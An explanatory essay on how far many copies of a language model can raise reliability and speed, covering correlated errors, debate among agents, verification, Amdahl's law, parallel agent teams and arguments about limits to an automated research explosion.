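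Suppose three instances answer the same question, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 72.9 percent of the time and exactly two are right 24.3 percent of the time, so the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. With five instances, the majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. But if there are only two possible answers and each instance is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of three is right only 35 percent of the time.

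### How many independent answers are a hundred copies worth?

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 if one instance's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 if the instances are always right or wrong together.

Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and let p be the chance of a right answer. The average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent answers that would give the same variance is therefore:

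effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Instances | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

Suppose 100 copies all give the same answer on 30 percent of questions and answer independently on the rest, and each copy is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of question. A vote among them is almost always right when they answer independently, but only 90 percent of the time when they all give the same answer. Overall, the vote is right 97 percent of the time, about the same as a vote among three independent copies.

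### Thirty copies in a debate

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in June 2026, Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna measured the effective number for teams of up to 30 agents. (The effect's name comes from Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data of 1913 showed people contributing less each as their group grew.) They let the correlation change with team size, as c × N^(−β), where N is the number of agents. The effective share of a team is then:

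effective number ÷ N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, the correlation stays at c and the effective number can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

Most of the agents ran small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They answered 724 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, 1,017 arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, it saw the other agents' answers in the debates, or only its own in a comparison condition called self-correction.

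| 30 Qwen2.5-7B agents | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and β, debate | 0.85 and 0 | 0.57 and 0.01 | 0.81 and 0 |
| c and β, self-correction | 0.84 and 0.01 | 0.34 and 0.25 | 0.78 and 0.01 |
| Effective number, debate | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Effective number, self-correction | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| All agents wrong with the same answer, debate | 30% | 26% | 48% |
| The same, self-correction | 24% | 3% | 35% |

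The effective numbers in the table measure how varied the answers are. They equal 1 when all 30 agents agree, even on the right answer, so a low number isn't always a problem. The last two rows are more worrying because the debating agents all gave the same wrong answer on almost half of the GPQA questions, and no method of counting votes can correct that.

Debate caused only part of the correlation. Before the agents exchanged anything, the correlation between their scores was already 0.96 on MMLU-Hard and 0.92 on GPQA, because the same questions were easy or hard for all the copies. Debate then helped individual agents somewhat. In teams of ten working on GSM-Hard, agents changed wrong answers to right ones about 18 times as often as the reverse. But the agents also converged on the most popular answer, so the team gained no more from debate than from self-correction. Both methods raised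 accuracy on GSM-Hard from about 10 percent to 26–28 percent, and their final scores were within 2 percentage points of each other on all three tests.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave agents other agents' answers to unrelated questions. The effective number on GSM-Hard was 6.4, about the same as with self-correction. This suggests that the gain usually credited to debate comes from having another try.

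Mixing models was the only change that kept the debate and raised the fitted ceiling on every test. In teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, the ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA. The measured improvement with 30 agents was much smaller, from 1.12 to 1.34, from 1.79 to 2.25 and from 1.15 to 1.27, so the mixed teams were still equivalent to fewer than three independent agents. When the formula was used to predict large teams from small ones, its average error was 27 percent for mixed teams, compared with 5 to 12 percent for teams of one model.

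Larger models gave more correlated answers, partly because better models agree on more right answers. With Qwen2.5-32B, the effective number of agents in a debate of 30 was between 1.03 and 1.24. Bertalanič and Fortuna predict the same for frontier models but tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a single agent. Their agents also had no tools, no separate roles and no way to check an answer, so the results apply to committees answering exam questions and not directly to teams that divide up a project.

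### Do different models make different mistakes?

The small gain from mixing models fits a larger study of models from many developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

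On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One possible reason is that the answer key has mistakes, so accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

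They also used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had independently picked a quarter of the applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. All the employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuited to it. Still, if one model underrates an applicant, another may not correct the mistake.

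### How one error reaches the whole team

In a team with an orchestrator, errors can spread from the orchestrator to its subagents and from the subagents to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator misunderstands the request, all its subagents work from the same wrong brief, and their reports may agree perfectly. If this happens 2 percent of the time, the team can't be right more than 98 percent of the time, however many subagents it has.

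Errors also travel from the subagents back to the orchestrator. If each report has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious error and the orchestrator uses the reports unchecked, a synthesis of 20 reports has an 18 percent chance of including at least one such error. With 100 reports, the chance is 63 percent.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures from a forecasting experiment. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticized one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

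*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count failures in multi-agent systems. It covers 1,642 records of runs by seven systems and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups, a classification called MAST.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
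| Verification | 23.5% | approving wrong output (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all runs. Many of the failures, such as ignoring instructions, can also happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information accounted for only 0.8 percent, which seems surprising given that agents in the coding experiments didn't tell each other enough. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in MAST's systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so they needed to tell one another less.

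The frequencies are also dated, because the systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current models probably ignore instructions less often, but failures to check work seem to have lasted longer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) covers 3,211 failed runs and attributes them more to failures to repair mistakes, verify answers and reach agreement than to agents' first mistakes. Problems with a moderator or hierarchy appeared in 43 percent of those runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST's categories, also finds that verification failures strongly predict whether a run will fail.

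All such counts depend on a judgment, usually made by another model, about what went wrong. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish without an error message, and model judges can disagree about the cause even when they see the same answer.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Errors can multiply within one long session too. METR summarizes an agent's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, because a task is a series of steps and any of them can end the attempt.

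The 50 percent horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less, and 99 percent only on tasks of less than a minute.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data:

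chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the overall failure rate. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6 rather than 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 20 percent of four-hour tasks instead of 6 percent, but its 99 percent horizon would be about 3 seconds instead of 52. Ord warns that these 99 percent figures are very uncertain. METR's formula fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long.

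Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the data can't support Hamilton's conclusion either, because METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1 percent chance of failure per minute and the other half have 10 percent. As tasks get longer, the success rate falls quickly at first because the agent fails the harder ones. Among tasks of 50 to 100 minutes, nearly all the successes are on the easier kind, so the curve falls only about 1 percent per minute. The chance of failure per minute therefore appears to decline, even though it is constant within every task.

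Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both mean surviving two hours of risk. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour task is harder. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found evidence against a constant or falling average hazard for five frontier models in the first data release. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one, so an apparent rise in hazard could just mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

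Whether errors multiply or cancel matters when deciding whether to split a task among several agents. Suppose agents have a one-hour horizon, and a four-hour task can either go to one agent or be split into one-hour parts among four agents, with nobody checking the parts.

| Hazard during the task | One agent, four hours | Four agents, one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 20% | 6% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 6% | 6% |
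| Rises (k = 1.5) | 0.4% | 6% |

Splitting the task improves reliability only if the hazard rises. But if a test can check each part, an agent can repeat a failed part without redoing the others. The team would then need an average of two attempts per part, or eight hours of work in total, and would nearly always finish.

### A million steps without an error

The clearest evidence that a system can control its errors comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so even a model that made one mistake in 1,000 moves would be expected to make more than 1,000 mistakes.

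For each move, the researchers used several new instances of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each instance received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The instances answered independently, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

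If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with this probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Here k is the lead required to win. Raising the result to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of getting every move right.

| Errors per answer | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
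| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. In the experiment, a lead of three votes was enough for the system to complete the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and here they nearly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped with these moves. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers with software instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

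Several features made the puzzle suitable. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no instance had to plan. A short description of the disks contained everything an instance needed to know, which avoided the loss of context that occurs in coding teams. Each move had one right answer, so the software could count identical votes. The moves were also about equally hard, and the error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

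Small steps were essential. With an error rate of 1 percent per move, the researchers' formulas imply that voting on blocks of 100 moves would cost about twice as much as voting on single moves. Blocks of 1,000 would cost more than 10,000 times as much, because the instances would almost never produce the same correct block. Most software and research can't yet be cut into pieces as small and uniform as these moves. Meyerson and colleagues consider finding such divisions an open problem, and note that a single step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long task.

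The experiment also shows little benefit from running very large numbers of instances at once. The votes on a move can run in parallel, but the moves must be made in order, so only a handful of instances had useful work at any moment.

### Why a test is worth more than another vote

A test or a proof checker can keep errors from spreading without a vote among instances. One way to compare these options is to consider a job of 100 parts, each 99 percent reliable.

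| Method | All 100 parts right | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per part, no checks | 37% | 100 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% | 300 |
| Majority of three, correlation of 0.3 | 73% | 300 |
| One attempt per part, and a test that catches 95% of errors | 95% | about 101 |

(The third row assumes that the three instances give the same answer 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. The last row leaves out the cost of running the tests.)

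The test does nearly as well as ideal voting with a third as many attempts, because agents redo only the parts that fail. Correlation between the agents also matters much less, since a program that fails a test fails even if a hundred agents approve it.

Tests help most when right answers are rare. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 10 percent chance of success and the failed attempts tend to agree. If the instances vote on the answer, adding more of them makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With a perfect checker, one success is enough, so 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of a solution and 44 give 99 percent. Checking doesn't help with a problem the model can never solve.

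The checker has to be very accurate, though. If it accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, only 69 percent of the answers it accepts on this problem will be right. If it accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, about 99 percent will be right.

A language model is often a poor checker of another model's answers because the two can make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own, it accepted wrong answers that matched its mistakes, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated models better than itself. A judge that runs code or looks up a source should do better, because its verdict then rests partly on evidence from outside the model.

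A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't share a language model's mistakes. Once Lean had accepted a lemma, the thousand agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could build on it without checking it again. Most work has no checker this reliable, but weaker ones still help. In one system that Cemri and colleagues studied, adding a verification step improved task success by 15.6 percent. They also found that superficial checks let errors through.

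Even a perfect checker can only compare the work with what someone asked for. If an agent translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tests based on a mistaken brief will likewise pass a program that does the wrong thing, and tests of separate parts can miss faults that appear only when the parts run together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore recommends checking the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the finished result. Checking the instructions often takes the least work, since a brief may be only a page long, and a mistake found there never reaches the subagents.

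## Which tasks gain from thousands of instances?

Steps that have to happen in order limit how much time extra instances can save, and some tasks have far more of these steps than others. For example, an instance has to check a brief before the work starts and can't check the finished result until the work ends.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, described this limit in 1967. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and n instances divide the rest equally, then:

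speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a job would take one instance 100 hours, 5 of which have to run in sequence. A hundred instances finish the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, so the whole job takes just under 6 hours, 17 times as fast as with one instance. Ten thousand instances finish that part in 34 seconds, but the job still takes 5 hours, so the speed-up is just under 20. Adding more instances can't raise it above 20, because the 5 sequential hours remain.

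| Share that runs in sequence | 10 instances | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

Very large teams therefore need jobs with almost no sequential part. If a job takes one instance 100 hours, 10,000 instances can finish it even 5,000 times as fast only if the sequential part takes no more than about 36 seconds.

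Real teams do worse than this, because the law leaves out the time instances spend communicating. But it also assumes that the job stays the same size. If 100 instances each did 95 hours of separate work after the same 5-hour start, they would do about 9,500 hours of work in 100 hours, 95 times as much as one instance. Extra instances are generally more useful for doing more work in a given time than for finishing one job sooner.

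### The critical path

Amdahl's law treats everything outside the sequential part as perfectly divisible. But in most projects, some steps need the results of others. The longest chain of such steps, measured in time, is the critical path, and the project can't finish in less time than this chain takes, however many instances work on it. For agents, the chain includes tool calls, experiments and waits for outside systems as well as the model's reasoning and writing.

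Faster instances shorten only the steps that the model performs. Suppose one round of work takes 2 hours of model output, 3 hours of software tests and a 5-hour experiment. A model that runs ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 8.2. If each round depends on the last, even an infinitely fast model could complete only three rounds in a day, and running a million instances would not raise that limit.

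Experiments can also become faster. Researchers often try out ideas on nanoGPT, a language model small enough to train in minutes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 proposed and tested changes to its training in successive rounds. The best combination, from the ninth round, cut the training time on eight H100s from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. For a researcher who needs the result of each full run before planning the next, this raises the maximum from 40 runs a day to 73. More instances and chips would allow more variants in each round, but they would not increase the number of rounds that fit in a day.

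Physical equipment also causes delays. *ENPIRE* (2026) pairs each coding agent with a robot, so several agents can test different ideas at once and copy one another's successes. Adding pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way of controlling the robots. But every extra agent needed an extra robot, and none of the models tested kept its robot or GPU busy all the time.

Institutions can be even slower. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for research on people and animals, legal agreements between universities, and access to protected genomic data, all of which take many months. A thousand instances could write the applications in an afternoon, but the wait afterwards would be just as long.

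### Independent items and broad research

Tasks that consist of separate items gain the most. OpenAI's October results in mathematics are an example. At about three hours per problem, one agent would need about 500 days to try all 4,000 problems, while 4,000 agents would need only as long as the slowest attempt. Adding agents stops helping once every item has one, or when a person has to read all the answers.

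Broad research also divides well, except that the lead agent has to plan at the start and combine the findings at the end. The Kimi team reports that its agent swarms shorten the critical path of large searches by a factor of 3 to 4.5. If 100 subagents took part, Amdahl's law implies that at least a fifth of the work was sequential or went to coordination. A thousand subagents would then make the same search less than 5 times as fast as a single agent would.

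### Search with a cheap check

Some problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, have many possible solutions and a program that can score each one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 such tasks to agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The researchers compared agents working separately, one big team that shared a forum, and several small teams, each with its own forum. They scored each setup only by its best solution.

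When agents work separately, extra agents are extra chances of a lucky result. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The best result improves very slowly as attempts are added. By exact calculation, the best of 100 attempts is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. Gains also flattened in the experiment, where 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 percent of the gain that 100 achieved.

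Working together raises the mean, which helps at every size. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52 points out of 100 and a team of ten averaged 79. The means and standard deviations that Wang and colleagues measured give these predictions for the best score:

| Total agents | Working separately | In teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 79 |
| 100 | 82 | 92 |
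| 1,000 | 90 | 100 (the maximum) |

By this estimate, 100 agents in small teams would beat 1,000 working separately. At 100 agents, the teams' measured advantage was 17 percent, somewhat more than the 13 percent predicted. The bell curve fits this task fairly well but fits others badly. It correctly predicted which arrangement would win on only 9 of the 12 tasks.

Ten teams of ten agents scored 27 percent higher on average than 100 separate agents across the 12 tasks, and did better on 10 of them. The gap was largest on formalizing Carleson's theorem, a task on which separate agents rarely made much progress. The best team scored 54.8 points on it, and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

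On the four tasks where the researchers compared them, ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent, and the team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64. Agents on a forum tend to copy the best solution so far, which spreads good ideas quickly in a small team but leaves everybody in a large one working on the same idea. The researchers ran each large team size only one to five times, so the size at which scores peak is uncertain. The forum also showed the largest teams only new and unread posts, and a better forum might have moved the peak.

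On the network task, giving a single agent more time helped very little. Its average score rose from 52.0 points after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours also used 12 hours of agent time in total, but they scored 5.4 points more than one agent working for 6 hours. For searches like this, parallel work seems to be a good use of computing power, provided the agents don't all end up in one conversation.

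### Tightly coupled software

In software, one agent's choices constrain the others', so the gains from adding agents shrink sooner than you would expect from the number of files. The largest Agensh team had 1,024 agents. The last 896 accounted for seven-eighths of the working time but raised the share of tests passed by only 4 percentage points.

How tightly the parts of a task are coupled depends partly on how people set up the work. When Carlini found a way to give the sixteen compiler-writing agents different bugs instead of the same one, the critical path became shorter even though they were still writing the same program.

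### Sequential experiments

Research by trial and error has the longest chains of dependent steps, because each result influences which experiment to try next. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that improve a program for training a language model. Each experiment changes the program, trains the model and measures how well it predicts text it wasn't trained on. The agents formed three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its weights. They reached a given score in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65.

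That is about half as many experiments, and the reduction in time could be larger. If each team ran one experiment at a time, the 34 experiments would take 12 rounds, compared with 65 for the single agent, but would use three times as many chips. The teams also searched more widely. In one comparison, their first improvement was a change that the single agent never proposed in 100 attempts. These results come from one training program, though, and the agents saw the test score throughout the search, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new text.

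Running more instances doesn't guarantee a wider search. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents turned a raw language model into a general assistant about as good as the version its developer had released. But the agents mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. Adding more agents that settled on the same recipe would have made little difference.

*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for the performance of N subagents that work on AI research for a time t:

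performance = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. Both logarithms produce diminishing returns. If β is 1, going from 1,000 subagents to 10,000 raises g by only a third. The formula fits the tested configurations closely, but it implies that with enough subagents, performance approaches 100 in any length of time, even a minute. That can't be true of a task with a critical path of several hours, and a good fit at small team sizes wouldn't reveal the problem.

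### Trammell's argument

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the same assumption in economists' models of research. A factory that doubles all its inputs can double its output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

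Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply. However many engineers join the project, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once would let more engineers contribute. Trammell calls tools and methods of this kind "parallelization technology", and counts Anthropic's agent teams among them. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

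effective effort = min(raw research inputs, inputs that current technology can use at once)

If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000 of them, a second million adds nothing until coordination improves. Trammell thinks raw inputs have usually been scarcer than the ability to coordinate them, and that automating research could reverse this.

In this account, one of the two bottlenecks in AI research is serial depth. A training run is a long series of computations that each depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten any of them. Researchers can't skip the series by trying every possible model at once, because even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions.

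The other bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. This is harder for copies of one model because their biases are correlated. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that fine-tuning and continual learning will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but considers their current lack of variety a severe limitation.

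In other ways, AIs may be easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with identical weights and contexts, so they don't need years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together when AIs replace people. The experiments with coding agents support the point about education better than the point about sharing, because the agents often left out information their partners needed.

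### Three kinds of growth

What happens after the jump depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, helps show why with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Each AGI in the model writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the AGIs' efficiency, so the same chips can run two AGIs instead of one. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but there are twice as many AGIs to write them. The doublings therefore come faster and faster, and in the model progress becomes infinite after eight months.

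The toy model takes for granted that a thousand AGIs write a thousand useful papers a month. Suppose instead that only some of them can work together usefully, and that this number grows with each doubling of efficiency. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

| Growth in the useful number per doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, as fast as the number of AGIs | 2.0 months | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
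| 1.75-fold | 2.0 months | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.5-fold, just enough to offset harder ideas | 2.0 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the top row, parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers and the usual conclusion holds. In the middle row, progress still explodes, but more slowly. In the bottom row, it continues at a steady rate, which could be much faster than today's.

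Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably cause an explosion, but he also thinks that forecasts of its timing leave out an important number that researchers have barely studied.

### The parallelism penalty

Standard growth models do include diminishing returns. In the one that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses, multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies the pace of software progress by:

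n^(α × λ)

The exponent λ is the parallelism penalty, which Forethought sets at 0.6, where 1 would mean no penalty. α is the share of progress that comes from researchers' thinking, as opposed to computing power for experiments, and Forethought assumes it is 0.5. With 30 times as many researchers, progress is 2.8 times as fast. If the same researchers instead think 30 times as fast, the penalty doesn't apply and progress is 5.5 times as fast.

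The penalty is there because some work can't be sped up by adding people. Forethought gives no reason for the value of 0.6. In a footnote, it says it knows of no good evidence about the value and refers readers to Tom Davidson's earlier forecasting model. To allow for the uncertainty, Forethought lets α × λ range from 0.15 to 0.6, so 30 times as many researchers could speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7.

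In *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a forum discussion of Davidson's model, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by five years under the model's best-guess settings and by two years under its aggressive ones.

Unlike Amdahl's law, the penalty sets no upper limit on the gains from adding instances, whatever its value. The comparison is inexact, because the penalty describes the pace of a whole field, while Amdahl's law describes the time to finish a single job.

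| Increase in researchers or instances | Forethought's median values | Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 100-fold | 4.0 | 17 |
| 10,000-fold | 16 | just under 20 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 63 | 20 |

Forethought's model is the more conservative of the two for increases up to about 20,000-fold. Trammell's objection matters most for the huge populations that come later in an intelligence explosion, unless the real ceiling is much lower than in this example.

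Trammell also questions how such models use history. Forethought estimates that AI software doubles about 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and any value above 1 means that automated research would speed itself up. Trammell accepts that a value below 1 would rule out an explosion without more hardware, but argues that a value above 1 isn't enough to predict one, because in the past the number of researchers never grew faster than people's ability to organize them.

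In some growth models, the supply of chips does put a ceiling on progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a formula in which thinking can't fully replace experiments. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply that, with a fixed stock of chips, unlimited researchers could speed up AI software progress by only 2- to 100-fold. Forethought considers a limit below 10-fold implausible, partly because better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. It also notes that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. More chips would raise this ceiling, but each experiment would take just as long until the chips or the methods became faster.

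### Experiments with growing populations of agents

Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. They would record the size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, then test how far better coordination tools move that point. The experiment has to separate the limits of parallel work from the way any project slows down as the easy improvements run out.

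Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. In a single team, extra agents stopped helping somewhere below 100, but 100 agents did better when split into ten teams. Both arrangements had the same problems and the same amount of time, so the difference very likely came from how the agents were organized. In Trammell's terms, a simple rule about who can read whose posts was an improvement in parallelization technology.

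Organization can also make agents perform worse. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager who assigned the work, teams of ten did worse on three tasks than ten agents working separately. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) also tests organization by comparing four research agents that work independently with four that share their experience and four that also have specialized roles. It doesn't vary team size in that comparison.

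The Agensh experiment used ten times as many agents as Wang and colleagues did, but its task was to rebuild an existing program rather than discover anything new. A version of Trammell's experiment with 1,000 agents would be feasible. If each agent had eight H100s for its nanoGPT runs, the experiment would need 8,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, using them for 12 hours would cost about $190,000, plus the cost of running the agents.
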